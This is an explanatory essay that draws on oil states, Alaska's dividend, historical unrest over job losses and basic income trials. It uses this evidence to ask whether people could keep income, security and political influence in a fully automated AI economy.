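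A government's dependence on resource money is by itself a poor guide to how well its people live. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when governments' revenue starts to resemble that of resource states. But by their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, while 73.5% of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also suffered long wars, and the $24 trillion of minerals still in its ground provide no income until someone mines them.

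### Income without influence in the Gulf

Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are prosperous but have little political influence. Their governments provide free healthcare and schooling, help with housing, and cheap electricity and water. Most employed Kuwaitis and Qataris work for the state, often in jobs that exist mainly to distribute oil money. Governments could do the same under full automation by paying people for work that nobody needs.

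These citizens are prosperous, but they have little power to protect what they receive, so they lack the security that viability requires. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. Qatar held its first election for a national legislature in 2021 and abolished such elections in 2024. Since 2024 Kuwait has also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which most state benefits depend. The government let some of them keep certain benefits at its own discretion.

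Migrants do most of the work in these countries. In Qatar and the Emirates, roughly nine residents in ten are foreigners, including the builders, cleaners and drivers. Qatar's minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and lodging or an allowance for them. Many migrants come because they can earn more than they could at home, but they don't share in the oil wealth. They can't vote, they rarely become citizens, and a worker who strikes risks deportation.

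The Gulf therefore complicates the idea that people have influence because others need their work. Migrants as a group are indispensable, but each one is easy to replace, and the law makes it hard for them to act together. Citizens are much less necessary to the economy but receive far more from it, because they are legally members of the country. This is encouraging for people who expect to lose their jobs to machines, provided they are already citizens of a rich state whose rulers continue to respect citizenship.

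### Norway's institutions and its fund

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and kept its prosperity and democracy. Autor and Kausik contrast it with mineral-rich economies where a few people control the wealth and workers get a low share of income. When Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969, it already had a stable democracy, honest courts, a capable civil service and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, gives these as reasons to doubt that other countries could copy its success.

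Norway invests its oil money in a national fund, which was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian when Drago and Laine wrote. The government's rule is to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is its expected return after inflation. At $300,000 per person, that is about $9,000 a year, so even one of the largest funds in the world would not replace most people's wages. The money helps pay for public services through the ordinary budget, which parliament approves every year, and is not paid to Norwegians individually.

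Norway also still depends on its people. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on work and spending, and most adults have jobs. Its experience shows that strong institutions can manage a huge windfall, but those institutions have never had to operate without taxpayers and workers.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closest to giving people a direct income from a shared resource. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues, chiefly oil royalties, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Politicians may spend its earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

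Under the formula in state law, the government adds up the fund's earnings over five years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the total would be $20 billion, and $2.1 billion would go to dividends. Shared among 630,000 people, that is about $3,300 each. Because the money comes from investments, the dividend could continue after the oil runs out.

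In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu examined whether the dividend makes people stop working. Everyone in Alaska can get it, so they had no comparison group within the state. They built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before 1982, and compared the two afterwards. To judge whether any difference could be due to chance, they repeated the comparison for states that had no dividend.

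They found no effect of Alaska's dividend on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. They suggest that some people may work less when they receive the money, but that recipients also spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. Employment gains were stronger in businesses that serve local customers, which supports this account. The method is less reliable than a randomised trial, because Alaska had only just finished its oil pipeline and is hard to match with other states. The dividend is also too small to live on. Under full automation, restaurants might respond to extra spending by buying machines instead of hiring waiters.

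For more than thirty years Alaska paid the dividend according to its formula, and politicians had good reason not to change it. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. When oil prices later collapsed, the state had little other money for schools and police because it has no state income tax or statewide sales tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

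State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2017. The state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the money each year, regardless of the formula, and the governor may veto it. A 2018 law then allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's value each year for dividends and public services together, so a larger dividend now leaves less of that money for services.

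The dividend has varied ever since. It was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 (including a payment towards energy costs) and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,300 in 2025 dollars. Voting has not been enough to restore the formula. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised full dividends, but the next year they received $1,606.

One reason is that voters also want public services and don't want an income tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10% of earnings for a family that makes $40,000 and 1% for one that makes $400,000. A flat income tax that raised the same $8,000 from the two families would cost the poorer one about $730 and the richer one about $7,270. People with high incomes therefore have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to a new tax, and they tend to have more political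 influence.

Alaska's experience suggests that voters can preserve a dividend for decades but may not be able to protect its size. The state constitution protected the fund's principal, which politicians have not spent, but not the payments, which shrank in the first serious budget crisis after oil prices fell. People would surely fight harder for a dividend that was their whole income, but a payment that large would also take up far more of the budget, making it the obvious place to look for savings.

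### How far oil resembles AI

Oil states depend on other people more than their budgets suggest. The Gulf states can import many of the engineers and soldiers they need, but foreigners can leave and soldiers can change sides. A government with automated workers and weapons would not face either risk.

Oil states also depend on countries that still need their own people. Oil is valuable because factories and drivers elsewhere buy it, and much of the equipment and medicine that oil money buys comes from countries with educated workforces. Foreign protection matters too, as when a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's government after Iraq invaded in 1990. If every large economy became fully automated, no country would have to keep its workers educated and healthy to supply the others. People unhappy with their government would also have fewer places to go, since no employer abroad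 would need them.

In other ways, the comparison with oil may be too gloomy. Many oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, and most Gulf citizens had no vote. The United States and several other countries leading in AI are rich and hold competitive elections, and their citizens would have some warning. Oil prices also rise and fall, which makes it hard for governments to keep their promises. An AI economy might produce much more per person than oil ever has.

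## Evidence from past transitions on whether compensating losers keeps order

Oil states have seldom needed most of their people's work. Industrial countries did, until machines or imports replaced part of that work and left many people without a living. These people could still riot, strike or, in some countries, vote. If an inclusive transition makes a stable order more likely, governments that compensated them should have faced less unrest than governments that didn't.

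### Britain's long wait for higher wages

British workers received little of the gains from industrialisation for about two generations. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840 (1.46 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.30). The labour share fell from about 60% to about half and did not recover until around 1900.

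Allen thinks that new technology raised the demand for capital and therefore profits, which owners saved and invested. Once they had built up enough capital to use the technology fully, wages grew too. Wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90%. But Victorian factories and railways needed people to run them, and under full automation a similar pause in wage growth might never end.

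The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes these figures. He believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly, so workers gained more than owners did. Other historians accept that wages stagnated but blame war, bad harvests and the tariffs that kept grain expensive.

The economist David Ricardo dismissed workers' fears of machinery when he spoke to Parliament in 1819, but by 1821 he had changed his mind. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) quotes him as writing that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Ricardo had realised that a machine could make a country richer and its workers poorer. The winners then gain enough to compensate the losers, but the market doesn't make them do so.

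### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers suffered a more sudden loss. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered machines let each worker thresh about five times as much, and water-powered ones about ten times as much. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. People called them the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the supposed author of threatening letters to farmers.

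*Rage against the Machines* (2020) compared 9,674 parishes to find out whether the machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth located machines using official surveys of farming and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6% of the others.

Low pay could explain that difference if the farmers who bought machines were also the ones who paid badly. The comparison could also understate the machines' effect if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying them. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that made farmers more likely to buy a machine but gave labourers no other reason to riot.

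Soil type can be used to test whether machines caused the riots, because early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and riots as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish were similar in population density, poor relief and the share of people working on farms, and they had similar amounts of unrest before 1830.

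Caprettini and Voth estimate from the soil comparison that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832. This is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Newspaper advertisements missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If each advertised machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect of a single machine is nearer to 0.7 riots (6.5 ÷ 9). The method also fails if wheat-growing parishes had some other grievance in 1830, such as being hit harder by the poor harvest.

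Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in more distant ones. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, because they could not use the soil comparison on so few parishes. If the difference is real, many labourers left for the towns instead of rioting, an option workers would not have under full automation.

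The riots also spread from place to place. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* examines this spread alongside local grievances. Parishes nearer to the first riot had more unrest, whatever machines they had. Compensating labourers in one village might therefore have prevented unrest in the next one too, and a comparison between the two villages would miss that benefit.

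The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The rioters may still have achieved more than most machine-breakers. Caprettini and Voth cite research that connects the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, though not to farm labourers. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that the use of new technology and patenting grew more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article omits this result.

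### Poor relief and food riots

Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let a society adopt machines without ruining the people who lose out. But England already had one in 1830. The Poor Law had required every parish since 1601 to support its poor by taxing property, and in the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France.

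Supporters of England's Old Poor Law hoped it would keep the peace as well as feed people. In 1683 the judge Sir Matthew Hale warned that in a country with many poor people, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, tested this idea by comparing poor relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years after each date.

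Counties with more relief per person had fewer food riots. Those with one standard deviation more relief, roughly the gap between an average county and a fairly generous one, had about half as many riots. Relief seems to have influenced whether a county had any riots more than how many it had.

This finding depends on the period. When Greif and Iyigun allow for changes that affected every county at once, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It returns, rather weakly, if they leave out the years after 1815. In those years, counties with more relief had more riots. They think relief had by then encouraged people to have larger families, which left more workers competing for the same jobs. It's also possible that counties with the most unemployment both paid more relief and had more riots, and that relief still prevented some riots.

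Greif and Iyigun tried to separate cause from coincidence by using each county's amount of usable land and its losses in the Black Death. Both measures are less convincing than the soil measure used in research on threshing machines. A county with more farmland grows more food, which could affect food riots directly. Relief was also associated with more protests over land and enclosure, in which people were defending their right to use common land rather than complaining about the price of bread.

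In a shorter article, *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth*, Greif and Iyigun report that disorder reduced innovation. If relief prevented disorder, it may have helped Britain industrialise, and the owners of the new machines would have benefited from the taxes they paid to fund it.

Parliament nevertheless made relief much harsher in 1834, only four years after the Swing riots began. In 1853 spending was still below its 1834 level, although the population had grown. The share of people on relief fell from 11.4% in 1803 to 2.4% in 1901. Large protests followed the new law, and the Chartists campaigned to give working men the vote, but there was no revolution. This shows that a state could cut relief and survive, but not that relief had been useless, because wages were rising by then and millions of people emigrated.

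### Budget cuts in Europe

Governments have withdrawn support many times since, so we can also check whether unrest rises when they do. *Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, compares budgets with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It counts the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year when spending was rising, and about four when governments cut spending by 5% of GDP or more. Tax rises made little difference.

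Recessions could explain this pattern, since they make people angry and force governments to cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth therefore control for economic growth and for lasting differences between countries. With these controls, a cut that is larger by 2.5% of GDP is associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of about 0.7. For the years since 1970, they can also control for unemployment, and the result is similar.

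Ponticelli and Voth then made a second estimate, using the fact that a government is more likely to cut spending the year after its neighbours do, whatever is happening at home. They counted only neighbours that had no unrest, so that protests spreading across a border would not distort the result. By this method, the same cut leads to 1.7 more incidents, ten times as many as in the first estimate. They suggest that the first figure was too low because governments avoid cuts when they expect riots. But neighbours also share economic troubles, which could bias the second estimate. Because the two estimates differ tenfold, we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

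These studies measure what happens when people lose support they already have. People who never received support might react less strongly, so the results apply best to an AI economy in which a government starts paying a basic income and later reduces it.

As the Depression deepened in Germany in the early 1930s, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) covers about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis won a larger share of the vote where austerity was more severe. These places also had higher death rates, which suggests that people there suffered more.

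Districts with worse finances may have both cut spending more and suffered more from the Depression itself. A 2017 version of *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* therefore compares pairs of districts on either side of a border, which had similar economies but different policies. It estimates that each standard deviation of extra austerity raised the Nazi share of the vote by 2 to 5 percentage points. The Nazis won 37% in July 1932, so austerity was at most one cause among several. District results also can't show which people changed their votes. Districts with high unemployment leaned towards the Communists, so many Nazi voters were probably people who feared losing the jobs or property they still had, and payments only to the unemployed would not have reached them.

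### Factory towns and coal towns

Imports can destroy jobs much as machines do. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American areas that faced more competition from Chinese factories with areas that faced less. To rule out causes within the United States, they measured the competition by the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Between 2000 and 2016, the more exposed counties moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, mainly white areas became more likely to choose conservative Republicans, and areas without a white majority became more likely to choose liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both.

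The same researchers estimated in an earlier note that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the growth in Chinese imports had been half as large. All three states were very close, so even a small effect could have decided them. Choosing a different party is not disorder, but it shows that economic losses can change who governs a country, including in places that never riot.

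The American government compensated workers who lost their jobs to trade for only a small part of their losses. In an earlier study, *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced an area's yearly household earnings by about $550 per adult. Government payments rose by about $58 per person. Less than a dollar of this came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for these workers. Most of the rest came from general programmes such as disability and medical benefits.

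Where help did reach workers, it seems to have reduced their anger. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that President George W. Bush lost votes in 2004 in places where people had lost jobs to foreign competition, but lost fewer where the government had approved more of those workers for assistance. But the government didn't approve workers at random. Workers in places with good unions or capable local officials may have applied more successfully and also had other reasons to stay calm.

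Spain treated its coal miners more generously. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with the mining unions to close most of the country's coal mines by the end of the year. Older miners could retire early, and younger ones would get retraining and work on restoring the land around the pits. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino (2024), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, found that the Socialists' vote share rose by about two percentage points more in mining municipalities than in similar places without mines, comparing elections before and after the agreement.

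This is good evidence that people may accept the loss of an industry if they help set the terms, but the agreement would be much harder to repeat on a larger scale. It promised €250 million over ten years, when a little over a thousand people were about to lose their jobs. That is up to €250,000 per job, although much of the money was for the wider region. The same amount for each of Spain's roughly 21 million jobs would cost more than €5 trillion, about three times the country's yearly output. A fully automated economy might be rich enough to pay this, but probably not in the first few years.

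### What money may not replace

Workers who receive compensation sometimes turn against the government anyway. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) describes how many people who lose out to automation vote for right-wing populists, and welfare payments have not prevented this. Jacobs calls it a puzzle because these populists often don't promise higher benefits, and people who care mainly about money should vote for parties that do. One explanation is that a skilled worker who loses a job also loses a respected place in the community, which a monthly payment doesn't restore.

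Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of the workers valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, 23% the company of other people and 17% the status. These proportions were much the same for rich and poor, and for office and manual workers. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but 20% said they would stay even if offered 120% of their salary.

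His results only partly fit the status explanation. The workers who cared most about status were willing to leave their jobs for the least money, typically 60% of their salary. More than half of them planned to start a business or look for another job, which they could not do if machines had taken all the work. Workers who valued their job mainly for the pay were the most eager to tear down political institutions. But among people who expected AI to damage their own industry, the belief that the political system is rigged rose most among those with other reasons for working.

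People's answers to a survey may differ from what they would do. Jacobs also works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey and is developing AI. Still, if he is right, a calm transition would require income and might also require something that would be hard for a government to supply.

### Order without compensation

Governments have also kept order for long periods by frightening people. China's Communist Party stayed in power through the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, and North Korea's ruling family stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands or more. Both governments controlled movement, information and the army so tightly that hungry people had little chance of organising.

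China's later economic reforms are closer to a technological transition. From the late 1990s, state companies laid off around 30 million workers, many of whom had expected a job for life. The government paid some of them a basic allowance and helped some find new work. It also jailed two leaders of the 2002 protests in the industrial city of Liaoyang. Fast-growing private companies hired many people. Because relief, repression and new jobs came at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed to keeping order.

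Ponticelli and Voth looked for signs of repression in their European data and found that budget cuts led to more unrest in full democracies but had no clear effect elsewhere, perhaps because governments there banned protests, broke them up or kept them out of the news. But they had only 267 yearly observations from countries that were not full democracies, too few to rule out an effect as large as in the democracies. An earlier version of the study (Ponticelli and Voth 2011) found that democracies and autocracies reacted in broadly similar ways.

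These cases show that a government can keep order without compensating losers. An argument for compensation based only on stability is therefore weak when the government has a cheaper way to stay in power. The cases don't, however, refute the idea that compensation helps to keep order.

### Whether compensation would work without leverage

The people in almost all these studies could still cause trouble for those in power. English labourers could burn barns, European workers could call general strikes, and German and American voters could change the government. The 2011 version of Ponticelli and Voth's study found that governments quickly reversed their policies when budget cuts led to unrest. The cuts were still as necessary as before, but protest had made them too politically damaging to keep.

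The philosopher Aksel Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that the more workers AI replaces, the more they will need new institutions and the less power they will have to obtain them. He thinks welfare states grew out of organised struggle, and contrasts this with a view he attributes to Steven Pinker, that countries spend more on welfare simply because they get richer. Both explanations fit the twentieth century, when rich countries also had strong unions and many voters.

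Evidence that compensation prevents riots doesn't show whether a government would keep paying it. Suppose a riot costs the government 100, relief costs 10 a year, and the chance of a riot without relief is 30% a year. If relief halves that chance, as it may have done in England, it saves the government 15 a year on average, so it is worth paying for. Now suppose automated police have already reduced the chance to 2%. Halving it saves only 1 a year, and a government that cares only about order would stop paying. Researchers would find that relief halves the number of riots in both cases. This is the same reasoning as in the threat-of-revolt model, and none of the historical studies tests what happens when the threat disappears.

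Spanish miners had strong unions and a long record of militant strikes, which may be why the government offered them such good terms. Groups with less power tend to get less, so they are missing from studies of generous settlements. We can therefore learn little from the success of those settlements about people who couldn't have demanded one.

Ireland in the 1840s shows how badly such people can fare. A potato disease destroyed the main food of the rural poor while Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, then the leading industrial economy. The government provided so little relief that about a million people died. Most of the poor had no vote, and many landlords evicted their tenants and used the land for livestock. The only attempted rising, in 1848, was small, and the police quickly defeated it. Extreme hunger had left people too weak and scattered to threaten anyone. The famine differs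 from automation because a crop disease caused it, and British prejudice against the Irish made it worse, but the people who lost their livelihoods still lived in a wealthy state that could do without them.

British coal miners kept more protection after they lost their power to strike. Their year-long strike failed in 1985, and most of the remaining pits closed over the next decade. Former mining areas stayed poorer than the rest of the country. But miners who lost their jobs received redundancy payments, and many later lived on sickness and disability benefits, which they claimed under the same laws as everyone else. As with pensions, other people's work paid for those benefits, and workers who might one day need them could vote.

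## Experiments that give people an income without work

British miners lost their jobs and workmates before they went on to benefits, so their later lives can't show how well people do on money they haven't worked for. Randomised trials are better evidence because chance decides who gets the money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports on the most thorough American trial. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on a much longer one in rural Kenya. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, ran another in 2017 and 2018.

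| | United States | Kenya | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got the money | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | About 23,000 adults, everyone in 195 villages | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | $0.75 a day, or about $500 at once | €560 a month |
| Length | 3 years | 12 years, 2 years or a single grant | 2 years |
| Comparison group | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month | 100 villages without payments | Other people on the same unemployment benefits |

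### A thousand dollars a month

The American trial ran in parts of Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, so $1,000 a month added 40%.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own incomes were about $1,800 a year lower, and their households' incomes were about $3,200 lower. Recipients received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so their households lost roughly 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar and ended up about $8,200 a year ahead.

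The size of the effect on jobs is less certain than its direction. Recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job according to surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports to the state. Vivalt and colleagues prefer a combined figure of 4.1 points.

Other American pilots look more encouraging. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments, also concludes that cash strengthens employment, but some of its evidence comes from recipients' own accounts. The trial in Texas and Illinois is probably the better guide to the effects of a lasting income, because it paid more than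 most pilots, and for longer, and its researchers could check survey answers against official records.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They didn't find better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. More of them thought about starting a business, but the number who did so didn't clearly increase. They reported spending $284 more a month, mostly on everyday goods and services. The true increase is probably higher, since people tend to under-report spending and these recipients saved very little.

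The money improved people's wellbeing and mental health for about a year, but by the second year neither was clearly better than in the comparison group. The Editors' *How "Effective" Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes the trial's health study, which found no improvement in physical health or in access to medical care. People may have got used to the money. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later. Some studies of lottery winners have found lasting gains in wellbeing, so the gains in this trial may have faded partly because of the size of the payments or because people knew they would stop.

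### A twelve-year promise in Kenya

GiveDirectly, the charity that makes the Kenyan payments, promised every adult in 44 villages $22.50 a month for 12 years. The charity puts Kenya's extreme poverty line at $33 a month. Adults in 80 other villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and those in another 71 got about $500 in two quick instalments. When interviewers visited in late 2019, all three groups had received roughly the same amount, but only the people in the 44 villages expected more.

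People in those 44 villages did not work less overall. They spent fewer hours on farm work for wages and more on their own businesses, mainly shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled. Households consumed about 5% more, with almost all of the increase in food, and ate more protein. Their spending on health and schooling didn't clearly change. People were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Faye and another of the economists, Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, so they have some stake in a good result.

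Comparing the groups is useful because supporting people includes giving them security. Villages with a two-year income gained fewer new businesses than those with a 12-year income, although that difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who expect years of payments have more reason to save up for something large, such as a shop's first stock. The $500 grants did at least as much for business as the 12-year income, but less for mental health. People who had put all their money into a shop had nothing to fall back on if it failed, unlike people with ten years of payments still to come.

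These results cover only the first two years. The villagers also improved their lives largely by finding other work, and under full automation a machine could probably run the shop more cheaply.

### Finland's unemployed

The Finnish trial changed the conditions attached to people's money more than the amount. The €560 roughly matched basic unemployment benefit after tax, but recipients did not have to look for work to get it and kept all of it if they found a job.

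Unemployed people who received a basic income in Finland's 2017–2018 experiment worked about as much as the comparison group in the first year. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. That difference is hard to interpret, because in 2018 the government began cutting benefits for unemployed people who did too little to find work, and the new rule affected more of the comparison group.

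Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less depression and loneliness. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey. If satisfied recipients were more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates the benefit. It is still plausible that people feel better when they can't lose their payments for missing an appointment.

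### What the trials left unchanged

In the American and Finnish trials, recipients' neighbours still went to work and the surrounding economy carried on as before. Paying a thousand people in Dallas and Chicago can't push up rents there, but paying every tenant might.

The Kenyan trial goes further by giving the money to everyone in a village. Prices in nearby markets did not clearly change, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. Wages in farming and building went up, and workers from outside seem to have taken the jobs that villagers left. Households also thought their land was worth more, and the increase exceeded all the cash they had received. Part of the increase reflects new buildings and other improvements, and part reflects a belief that the same land would now sell for more. This benefits landowners but not people who rent or hope to buy. The payments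 could also affect people who did not receive them, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* would like the researchers to measure how people in neighbouring villages fared.

The payments were also small. A worker who went from earning $40,000 to living on only the American payment of $12,000 would lose 70% of their income. The trials added to what people already had or swapped one benefit for another, and none replaced a normal wage. Charities or taxpayers supplied the money, so no trial depended on collecting it from the owners of machines. Alaska's dividend reaches nearly the whole population, but it is even smaller.

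The effect of these payments on how much people work attracts the most attention today, but it would matter least under full automation. If people work less now, the economy produces less and the government collects less tax. If machines could do the work as well and as cheaply, society would lose almost nothing when people worked an hour less. The important question would be whether people were content with the free time. The American trial provides little evidence on this because most recipients kept their jobs.

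### What work provides besides pay

Jacobs, whose survey found that most workers value their jobs for more than the money, also gives a formula for the income someone would need in order to leave a job willingly:

T = M + (N₁ − N₀) ÷ α

T is that income and M is the person's salary. N₁ is everything else they get from working, such as purpose, company and status. N₀ is how much of these they would have without the job, and α is how much they value an extra dollar. T is higher than M for someone who would miss the job and lower for someone who would be glad to leave it.

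Jacobs asked people with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, then 70%, and so on up to 120%. A slight majority would have quit for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less. So the typical worker on $60,000 would apparently give up $12,000 a year to be free of the job. People who valued the work itself asked for only about two to six percentage points more than those who worked mainly for the money, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on the same salary.

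These offers were hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would feel after a year at home.

An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh tested the value of work more directly. The economist Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 people into a group that got paid work, a group that got the same amount of money without working, and a comparison group. Work improved people's mental wellbeing much more than the money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. But refugees in the camps had few legal ways to earn a living and little else to do, so people with more freedom and money might miss work less.

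The closest example of a whole community without work is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Most families then depended on unemployment relief. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues expected people to use their free time, but found they did less than before. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though they had become free. Relief payments were small and temporary, so poverty and fear could explain much of the apathy.

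Unemployment can also be easier to bear among other people without jobs. The economist Andrew Clark found in British surveys from the 1990s that losing work hurt men's wellbeing less where more of the people around them were unemployed. If much of the harm comes from failing to do what everyone else does, that harm should shrink when hardly anyone has a job.

### Retirement as a counterexample

Hundreds of millions of people are retired, and many of them live well without jobs. Researchers can't measure the effect of retirement just by comparing retirees with workers, because illness pushes some people to retire. Studies of people reaching pension age mostly find that their wellbeing stays the same or improves, but the evidence on memory and physical health is mixed.

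The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans over many years and found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired. People who retired from a job showed no comparable change. The unemployed people's days changed little after they retired, and they did not generally become richer, but as pensioners they were no longer expected to work.

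Retirement is good evidence that people can live contentedly without work if they have enough money and others respect their position. It is weaker evidence about a society where nobody works, because pensioners can look back on decades of jobs and raising families, while a 20-year-old who never expects to be needed would have no such past. Pensioners also tend to have homes, savings and friends of their own age with free time, which a basic income wouldn't automatically provide.

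### Living standards, security and influence

The trials provide better evidence about subsistence than about prosperity. In Kenya, people who received a small, reliable payment ate more and better food, and they did not waste the money. Recipients in the United States and Finland lived a little more comfortably, but none of them had to build a good life on the payment alone, so retirement is a better guide to prosperity without work.

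The trials provide almost no evidence about political influence. The American payments did not change recipients' political views or how much they took part in politics, and *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) reports little change even in who made decisions at home. *New Research*, a list of papers by the economist Sarah Miller, who worked on the trial, mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. The trials could not show how a government would treat people it no longer needed, because recipients and comparison groups lived under the same governments, which still needed workers and taxpayers.

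A trial in Ontario, Canada, showed how little say recipients can have over whether their payments continue. In 2017 the province began paying a basic income to about 4,000 people on low incomes and told them it would last three years. Voters elected a new government in June 2018. Its party had said during the campaign that it would let the trial finish, but within weeks the government announced that it was ending it. Some recipients had already signed leases or enrolled in college because they expected three years of payments. They protested and went to court, but the payments stopped in March 2019.

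## Measurements of the economy and politics in 2025 and 2026

The newest economic data can show whether the changes the models predict have begun. In the United States, which has some of the most detailed figures, the labour share is falling and young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations. But most people who want a job have one, and pay is still rising.

### Jobs and pay

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). They had still added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 through October, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Hindustan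 Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), which reports these averages, attributes the 2025 slump to uncertainty over trade policy.

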